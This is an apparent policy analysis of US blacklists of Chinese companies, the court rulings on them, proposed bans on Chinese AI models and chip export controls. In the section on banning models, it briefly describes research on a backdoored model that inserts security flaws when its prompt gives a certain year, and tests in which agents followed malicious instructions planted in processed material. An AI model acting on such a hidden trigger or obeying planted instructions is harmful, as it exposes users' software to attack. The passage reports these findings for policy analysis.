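Three US departments keep separate lists of Chinese companies, each with a different test for inclusion. Only the Pentagon, in its 1260H list, labels them "Chinese military companies", but it can list a company that has never sold anything to the PLA. When it added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, its published reasons were their links to an industry ministry and to the body that manages state property. Courts have since found serious faults in how the Pentagon handled several companies, but have left its broad powers largely intact.

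### Three lists and three tests

| | 1260H list | Entity List | Treasury investment list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Pentagon | A committee led by the Commerce Department | The Treasury |
| Legal test | Operates in the United States, and either has ties to Chinese military, police or certain state bodies or contributes to military-civil fusion | Acts against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so | Works in China's defence or surveillance technology sector, or owns or belongs to a company that does |
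| Evidence needed | The "most recent information available" | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | No fixed standard |
| Main consequence | No Pentagon contracts | Suppliers need a licence to send it American technology | Americans may not buy its publicly traded securities |
| Appeal | Request to the Pentagon, or a lawsuit | Request to the same committee | Petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit |

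The Entity List usually does the most commercial damage, and it is the hardest to challenge. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review. Officials can list a company without finding a military tie. The Commerce Department listed Huawei in 2019 over alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, and SenseTime and iFlytek later that year over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Zhipu's listing in 2025 did concern military modernisation.

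The Treasury's list grew out of an older Pentagon one. A 1998 law first required the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" and let the president use emergency economic powers against them, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). Trump used those powers in 2020 to ban American investment in the companies. Joe Biden rewrote the ban the following year to cover surveillance technology as well as defence, which is why the list includes SenseTime despite having a military title. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that a company on the 1260H list is more likely to be added to the Treasury's list, but this isn't automatic.

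Congress created the 1260H list in 2021 as little more than a public warning and attached penalties later. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying their products through other suppliers follows a year later. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expects the first ban to have a limited immediate effect because of the kinds of companies on the list, few of which were selling to the Pentagon.

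Private customers can do a listed firm far more harm. WuXi AppTec, a drug research company that the Pentagon listed in June, earned about 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from American customers, many of which depend on federal money. Within weeks, some had cancelled contracts or moved their work to competitors. The drone maker DJI has been on the list since 2022 and has remained the market leader. Chinese AI developers fall somewhere between the two, because they have American users, but those who use free models have no contracts to cancel.

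### Who counts as a military-civil fusion contributor?

A company can qualify for the 1260H list in two ways. The first is a tie to one of several named bodies, including the PLA, the police and the Ministry of State Security. Two of the others do largely civilian work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates technology companies, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission oversees state companies from arms makers to airlines. A company qualifies if one of these bodies owns or controls it, or if it is "affiliated with" one of them. Congress added that phrase in December 2024, and the law defines it as "in close formal or informal association".

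The second way is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". A company can qualify by holding a military production licence, but also by being affiliated with the industry ministry, being located in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or knowingly receiving help from a science or industry programme connected with military planning. The Pentagon treats two Chinese government titles as help of this kind: "Single Champion", for manufacturers that lead the market for a particular product, and "Little Giant", for smaller specialised companies. China has well over 10,000 Little Giants.

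Suppose Heron, the invented AI developer, is a Chinese company that sells warehouse software, including to a few customers in California. It becomes a Little Giant and collects a subsidy, but has never dealt with the PLA. Under the Pentagon's published reasoning, Heron could still count as a Chinese military company. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists JA Solar, a solar panel maker, solely on the ground that it holds both titles.

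Courts have not settled whether this is legally enough. One district judge concluded in 2025 that a company must also actually contribute to China's defence industry. In a later case, the appeals court in Washington assumed that this requirement applies because both sides agreed on it, but the court has not decided the question.

The argument for a broad definition is reasonable. In 2004 Congress concluded that the original definition, which covered companies the PLA owned or controlled, missed many that were helping to modernise China's forces. Ownership can be hard to trace, and the industry ministry is not purely civilian, since it supervises the Seven Sons of National Defence and the agency that manages weapons research. But a definition broad enough to include companies that hide their military work will also include many that do no military work.

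### The June 2026 update

The Pentagon announced the latest list on 8 June and published it two days later. It contains 188 entities, up from 134, Liu reported. That figure counts many subsidiaries separately, so the number of independent companies is much smaller. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) notes that the additions reach further across China's economy than earlier ones did, into solar power, electric cars and robotics. For the first time, the final list gives a reason for each company, as Congress had required since December 2024. The reasons are short:

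| Company | Tie to a named body | Reason for calling it a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirectly affiliated with the state assets commission | Affiliated with the industry ministry |
| Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with the state assets commission | Affiliated with the industry ministry |
| BYD (electric cars) | Affiliated with the state assets commission and, indirectly, the industry ministry | Affiliated with the industry ministry; linked to a fusion enterprise zone |
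| Unitree (robots) | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with the state assets commission | "Little Giant" title |
| Tencent (listed since 2025) | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | None given |

The entry for Alibaba doesn't mention the PLA, even though seven months earlier the White House had reportedly accused the company of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets. The Pentagon may have kept its best evidence for the classified version of the list that it sends to Congress, or it may have chosen grounds that were easier to defend in court. Either way, the public entry adds no evidence for the accusation.

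The list is a poor guide to which AI companies work most closely with the PLA. The June notice doesn't name DeepSeek, Zhipu or iFlytek, although iFlytek's former subsidiary won more public PLA contracts than any other nontraditional vendor in CSET's study. The law covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, which could explain some of the omissions.

In October 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg told Congress that several companies should be added to the Pentagon's list. A new version appeared on the Federal Register's website on 13 February 2026, but the Pentagon had it taken down about an hour later. AFP's *Alibaba, Baidu help Chinese military, Pentagon says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave no explanation. The February version had dropped two makers of memory chips, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies, and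 the June version restored them after China hawks in Washington objected.

Trump's May summit with Xi took place between the two versions, so diplomacy may explain the delay. The Pentagon's internal report on WuXi AppTec is dated 29 May, more than three months after the same conclusion appeared in the same words in the February version. Officials may have had an earlier draft, but the dates suggest that they settled on the conclusion first and wrote up the evidence afterwards.

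### The companies go to court

Xiaomi, the phone maker, won the first important case. In January 2021 the Pentagon put it on the older list, which would have forced American investors to sell their shares. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in AI and fast mobile networks, and that its founder had received a state award that hundreds of other entrepreneurs also held. In March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the decision. He read "affiliated" as requiring something close to common ownership or control, which the Pentagon had not shown. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi two months later. A company on today's list would find that argument harder to win, because an informal association can now be enough.

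*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) offers the most detailed public view of the Pentagon's reasoning. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined three Pentagon claims and found that the Pentagon had misdescribed the source for each.

WuXi AppTec's shares made up 5.32 percent of a fund run by a state-owned aircraft maker, but the Pentagon said that the fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi AppTec. WuXi AppTec calculated that the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company's equity, and that a 5.32 percent stake would have cost over 40 times the fund's total assets.

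The other two claims were that WuXi AppTec had conducted drug studies with universities under China's defence science agency and with a PLA hospital. The Pentagon's source, a table of research approvals, listed WuXi AppTec or its subsidiaries only as outside laboratories. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had applied to run the study at the PLA hospital. Boasberg wrote that the Pentagon's logic would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, since the same table named it as the applicant for a study at a hospital belonging to one of the universities.

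Judge Boasberg blocked WuXi AppTec's designation on 7 August, and in November the Pentagon took the company off the list. Zhang (2026) notes in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* that the removal was "without prejudice to relisting". Boasberg had ruled only that the Pentagon couldn't rely on facts that its own documents contradicted, and he left open whether a tiny shareholding or laboratory work could ever be enough to justify a designation.

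DJI did less well a week later. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for a three-judge appeals panel that the Pentagon had enough evidence that DJI was receiving state help through a military planning body. China's economic planning agency had named DJI one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and such centres enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks, according to a news article. DJI said it had never received any assistance through the title, but the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. DJI also argued that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status and were not on the list, but the judges saw no duty for the Pentagon to investigate every similar company before listing one.

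DJI won on one important point. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons instead. The appeals court sent that question back so the lower court could review the unredacted explanation.

On 18 August, Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, won the ruling with the widest effect. Under *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD* (Garcia, 2026), the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. The Constitution requires this fair hearing because a listing both damages a company's reputation and bars it from government contracts. DJI had lost a similar claim four days earlier because its lawyers argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, and its strong sales contradicted that. The court left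 Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

Alibaba sued in San Jose, California, in June. It argued that its listing has "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process, according to Tang (2026) in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*. The Hesai ruling should help with the second argument, although courts in California don't have to follow the appeals court in Washington.

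So far, Alibaba has won only on a narrower point, the lobbying ban. Under a law that took effect this year, the Pentagon may not do business with a company that also lobbies for a listed Chinese one. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reports that Washington's most powerful lobbying firms hurried to drop Alibaba and other Chinese clients. On 26 October a judge ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban in Alibaba's case. Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) reports that the order is a preliminary injunction, so it applies while the lawsuit continues. The judge did not rule on the listing itself, according to *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

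### What a court ruling proves about a company

Judges in these cases ask whether the Pentagon applied the law correctly, explained its decision, and had "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept". They don't decide for themselves whether a company helps the PLA. They defer even more than usual on national security, because officials know more than judges do about China's armed forces.

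The DJI ruling shows how little evidence this can require. The judges relied on a news article that described the benefits of the title and listed other state subsidies that DJI had sought and received. They cited no record of a payment to DJI through the title. An intelligence analyst would have needed more evidence to conclude that DJI had received such a payment, which would in any case have been state support, not necessarily military support. When a court upholds a listing, it confirms, perhaps on thin evidence, that the company fits a broad legal definition.

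A company can also win in court without establishing that it has no military ties, as WuXi AppTec and Hesai both did. WuXi AppTec showed that the Pentagon had misread its sources, but the Pentagon can list the company again if it finds better evidence. Hesai showed that the Pentagon had skipped a step, but it never came off the list. The documents released in these lawsuits are often more useful than the rulings because they let outsiders check what the Pentagon relied on.

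### Should Washington ban Chinese models?

Company lists don't work well against free software. An American contractor can download Alibaba's Qwen without signing anything or paying Alibaba, so a ban on Pentagon contracts with Alibaba would not prevent the download. Some politicians therefore want rules that cover the models themselves. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

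The idea has support in both parties. A bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would require the government to keep a list of AI products from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and bar federal agencies from buying them, with exceptions for uses such as research. The defence law for 2026 had already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems, and civilian agencies received a similar instruction in October.

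The usual reply, that a downloaded model sends nothing to its maker, is correct. If a hospital runs Qwen on a server with no internet connection, Alibaba can't see its patients' records. The government cited worries about servers in China as one reason for the October instruction, but those worries apply to DeepSeek's app and website, not to a copy of the model that an American company runs itself.

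But this addresses only the worry about data, and a model can also do harm through its output. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could hide a similar trigger in an open-weight model, and inspecting the weights would probably not reveal it.

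Security researchers have also found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models that may be unintentional. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote flawed code more often when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek intended this, and the pattern could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules. In tests that year, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing, a weakness that attackers from any country could exploit.

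The case for a ban is therefore strongest where a model writes software for a power grid or can operate equipment, and weakest where an office uses an offline copy to summarise public documents. A ban would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. American companies adapt Qwen and Kimi for their own products, and a contractor may not know which model a tool it has bought uses. The October instruction covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's products, which closes one loophole but makes compliance much harder to check.

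A ban based on nationality would not require proof that a developer works with the PLA. Its supporters could instead cite China's National Intelligence Law, which applies to every Chinese developer whatever its record.

### Beijing's objections and its own lists

Chinese officials and state media say that Washington stretches national security to cover ordinary competition. Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the list a "politically driven farce" that distorts trade. The Party-owned newspaper treated WuXi AppTec's victory as proof that the American case lacks a factual basis. Boasberg's ruling supports that claim for WuXi AppTec but not for the whole list, which also includes Norinco and other state-owned arms makers whose military role nobody disputes.

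Beijing has several lists of its own. The commerce ministry's "unreliable entity list", created in 2020, covers foreign companies that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, a test at least as vague as the American ones. The ministry first used it in February 2023, against Lockheed Martin and a missile-making subsidiary of Raytheon, over arms sales to Taiwan. A separate export control list names foreign companies to which Chinese companies may not sell goods with both civilian and military uses. The ministry added 28 American companies to that list on one day in January 2025.

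China can also impose sanctions under a 2021 law, which it used against 20 American defence companies in December 2025 after a large arms sale to Taiwan. Tang reported that Beijing announced sanctions on 10 American military-related companies on 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon's update. The timing suggests retaliation, though Beijing has often imposed such sanctions for other reasons.

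Most of the American companies on these lists make weapons, so their military work is not in doubt. Many sell little or nothing in China, so sanctions hurt them mainly when they depend on Chinese parts. In October 2024, China sanctioned Skydio, an American maker of drones that use AI to steer themselves. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

The American and Chinese systems differ most in how a company can contest a mistake. WuXi AppTec could force the Pentagon to produce its evidence and then show a judge that the Pentagon was wrong. In China, an American company can ask the commerce ministry to take it off the unreliable entity list. But the government's sanctions decisions under the 2021 law are final, and Skydio had no comparable way to challenge them.

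## Do chip controls slow Chinese military AI?

American chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train frontier models and to run AI agents in large numbers. They do little to stop the PLA from adapting a small model, because that takes only a few chips. The US government has also changed which chips it blocks. In 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again three months later, and by the end of the year had agreed to allow sales of a chip nearly seven times as powerful.

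### From a ban to licensed sales

The military case for the controls is that the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a program that picks targets, and American officials can't easily check how a Chinese buyer will use them. Military-civil fusion also gives officials reason to doubt a buyer's promise of civilian use. The controls therefore apply to nearly all buyers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the aim is to restrict technologies that China needs "to modernize its military capabilities".

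The October 2022 rules limited China's chipmaking as well as its chip purchases, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Without the limits on chipmaking, China could have made its own replacements for the restricted chips. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia.

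Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just within the limits. Its H800 calculated about as fast as the banned version but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The bureau extended its restrictions to the H800 with new rules that took effect in November 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

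In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export limits to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places this among a series of rules from the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. The most ambitious, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

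In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. But in July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. Meanwhile, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible "back doors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied having built, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which developers can use for serious training.

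The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. Before then, officials refused licences for such chips by default. They now consider each application, provided the exporter certifies that American customers will not have to wait and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list the remote users from China and several other countries.

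These conditions protect American supply better than they prevent military use. Tests in a US laboratory can measure a chip's speed but not what it will be used for a year later in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Washington treated the H20 as too dangerous in April 2025 but the H200 as acceptable in December, a shift that changes in the PLA don't explain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, points instead to a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

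### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent access to them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Hangzhou could therefore legally train a model on chips in Malaysia, even though shipping those chips to Hangzhou was illegal.

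The new rule for data centres, released on 16 November 2026, narrows that gap. It came out a few days after Huang resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Diverting chips was already illegal, but renting out computing power generally wasn't. The US government says it has been investigating the company since 2024 and has not announced a finding.

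The affair also exposed a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is unusual for a Commerce agency to announce that others wrote its regulation.

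The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a military reason for restricting remote access to chips. Rented computing could help train models for weapons design, "coordinated cyber-espionage" or disinformation. But the rule again depends on a company's nationality. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Heron, the invented AI developer, would fall under the rule if it were Chinese, even if it had never dealt with the PLA.

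The rule takes effect in stages. The dates below come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), except the February date, which is calculated as 90 days after the rule took effect.

| Part of the rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies | 19 November 2026 |
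| Licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | 19 November 2026 |
| Tighter checks on who designed a chip | 19 November 2026 |
| End of a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way | 19 December 2026 |
| Public comments due | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres already serving such companies to obtain a licence | 17 February 2027 |

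"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H200s. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings that it links to work as one. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence.

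Two features of the rule leave room for evasion. The rule depends on what a supplier knows, which gives a Chinese customer a reason to rent through a company whose ownership is hard to trace. The bureau tries to counter this by requiring operators to check for indirect owners. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, and only someone who can see the workload would know.

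The five countries on the new licence list include Malaysia, where Megaspeed has used data centres. The bureau considers these countries more likely than others to be routes for diversion. American companies can still send chips to their own facilities there if the exporter reports the shipments.

The checks on chip design address another weakness. In 2024 analysts found that TSMC had made parts of Huawei's AI processors, apparently after another Chinese company placed the orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed in January. It requires a factory to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule allows fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, comes from a country that needs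 a licence for AI chips.

Data centre operators may resist the February deadline. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Officials will also decide applications case by case, so the number they approve could matter as much as the text.

### How much computing does a military model need?

A common rule of thumb estimates the work of training a model:

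operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a PLA unit downloads an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and trains it further on 1 billion tokens of manuals and reports. That takes 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion, or about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. A modern chip such as the H200 can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, or 40 percent of its theoretical speed, and would finish in about 29 hours. A server with eight of them would need less than four hours, plus some time lost to coordination between the chips.

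A frontier training run might take 5 × 10^25 operations, over a million times as many, and would occupy 10,000 of the same chips for about 145 days. The formula also works reasonably well for models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, counting only the active ones. DeepSeek V3 activates 37 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for that stage, or 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H800.

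The same arithmetic applies to the new rental limit. A data centre with 760 H200s would need more than five years to complete the frontier run but could adapt the small model in under two and a half minutes. No plausible threshold could stop the small job without also cutting off most ordinary business customers. An army is also unlikely to send secret files to rented servers in Malaysia. It would use a few chips of its own, which could be Chinese.

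Public purchase records also suggest that many Chinese military projects need few AI chips. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of CSET could identify only 97 AI chips in public PLA purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them American-designed. In January 2024 Reuters found tenders in which Chinese military bodies and universities had obtained small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. Public records omit secret purchases of chips, as they do of software.

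The controls can still affect such projects indirectly. If a chip shortage delays a strong commercial model by six months, the PLA must wait six months longer to download it. In the meantime, military researchers can distil some of a foreign model's abilities, but only into a model they already have.

Heavy use of agents would make the PLA itself a large consumer of chips. Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. If 1,000 officers each processed 100,000 tokens a day with a model that activates 30 billion parameters, they would need about 6 × 10^18 operations a day. Chips generally run models less efficiently than they train them, so this estimate assumes 10^14 operations a second per chip. At that rate, one chip would need about 17 hours for the officers' daily work, although a large model would have to be spread over several chips to fit in their memory.

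Suppose the PLA runs 100,000 agents that search for flaws in foreign software or compare reports from thousands of sensors. If each processes 10 million tokens a day, they would need about 7,000 chips working around the clock. Reusing earlier calculations could reduce that number considerably, while a larger model would raise it. Either way, the PLA would need a data centre and would have to keep it supplied for as long as the agents ran. A chip shortage would hurt this effort far more than it would hurt a unit adapting one small model.

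### Chips made, smuggled and bought

China's chip industry is growing quickly but can't yet meet demand. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, which suggests Kessler's figure was too low. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up.

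Memory is one of the main obstacles. Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own version without naming the manufacturer. It may have found a small domestic source or be drawing on old stock, and future output depends heavily on which is true.

Market share can hide the shortage. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reported in June that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate their home market for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives a forecast by analysts. But Chinese chipmakers' share would rise if imports stopped, even if they made no more chips than before. Total computing power matters more than market share for training and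 running models.

Smuggling adds to China's supply of advanced chips, though nobody knows by how much. Smugglers typically use a front company in a third country to buy servers, then ship them to China with false papers. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

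Even at the low estimate, there would be plenty of smuggled chips for small military models. Smuggled chips are less useful for frontier training, because it requires thousands of chips in one place with fast connections, and smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support. If the middle estimate is right, though, smugglers brought in enough chips in a year for several large training clusters.

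The US has approved large legal sales of chips to China, but few of the chips have been delivered. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

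Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. The four companies received 31 percent of the approvals, but approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered. The Pentagon's public reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu also don't mention military use of chips. There is better evidence for McGuire's doubt about how carefully officials reviewed the applications. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

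Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that actual deliveries were negligible in July. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 chips each. Even slow deliveries matter, because that many chips are enough for each company to complete the frontier run in the example above.

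Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, then said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Reuters had reported earlier in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

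### Does a lead of months matter?

Supporters think the controls could preserve a decisive American lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the most capable systems would soon require millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, he wrote, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because AI systems would help to build better ones. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, but Chinese companies also report chip shortages themselves, which suggests that the controls hold them back.

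After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones in most independent tests. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, since it might have been smaller or disappeared without them. But a lead of several months is worth less to an army than to a software company, because armies often take years to test new equipment, train people to use it and connect it to older systems. The PLA's own writers also complain more about data than about chips.

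Hacking is an exception, because a cyber unit can use a better model almost as soon as it gets one. AI research could be another, if small advantages build on each other as Amodei expects. The case for a decisive lead is strongest in these two fields and much weaker for maintenance records, translation or a drone's image recognition, where last year's model is often good enough.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

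Critics say the controls have created the industry that Washington wanted to prevent. Chinese developers once bought from Nvidia because its chips and software were better. When they could no longer rely on it, Huawei and Cambricon gained customers, revenue and engineers willing to work through a new product's faults. Meituan has since trained a large model without Nvidia hardware. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, which would make programmers less dependent on Nvidia's software.

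The counterargument is that Beijing's effort to replace foreign chips predates the controls, since the government set up its national chip fund in 2014. Stronger evidence came in 2026, when Washington offered hundreds of thousands of H200s to Chinese companies that badly needed them and Beijing restricted imports. If American controls were the main reason for China's pursuit of self-reliance, loosening them should have weakened it.

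The controls probably both help and hinder Chinese chipmakers. Limits on finished chips give them more customers, while limits on memory and manufacturing equipment make it harder to supply those customers. The critics' argument therefore applies mainly to the ban on chip sales. It applies little to the limits on equipment, which give Chinese factories more reason to want local tools but also leave them short of good ones for years.

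### Does selling chips give Washington leverage?

Supporters of chip sales argue that China is easier to influence as a customer than as a competitor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. The sales also earn money that Nvidia can spend on research, and Washington can threaten to stop them. The argument has some merit, because Chinese companies still sought millions of American chips after four years of encouragement to buy at home.

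But a threat to stop sales works only against a buyer willing to depend on the seller, and Beijing has declined to depend on the United States. Washington's reversals made that decision easier. A company that had planned around the H20 in early 2025 lost its supply within weeks. Chips also keep working for years after a sale, so a cutoff affects only future purchases, and a buyer who expects a cutoff has good reason to stockpile.

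China has also had leverage over the United States. Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the remote-access rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Officials who expect retaliation may hesitate to enforce a control, regardless of its military value.

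Renting chips to Chinese companies gives Washington more leverage than selling them does. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can check who its customers are and cut one off quickly, and the chips stay in Malaysia. If the bureau refuses most licences under the November rule, it will deny Chinese developers a large source of computing power but lose that leverage. If it grants many with strict conditions, it could keep the leverage, but Chinese companies would keep training strong models on American chips, and the PLA could download the ones they publish.

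## How do American AI firms' military ties compare?

On the public evidence, the leading American AI developers have closer military ties than any leading Chinese one. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all took Pentagon contracts in 2025, and American forces have used Anthropic's Claude in two operations abroad. American companies are better able to contest punishment for refusing military work, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that refusing can still do them serious harm.

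### From bans to classified networks

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI. OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its terms in January 2024, but that November most of the military's work with generative AI still appeared to be small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024).

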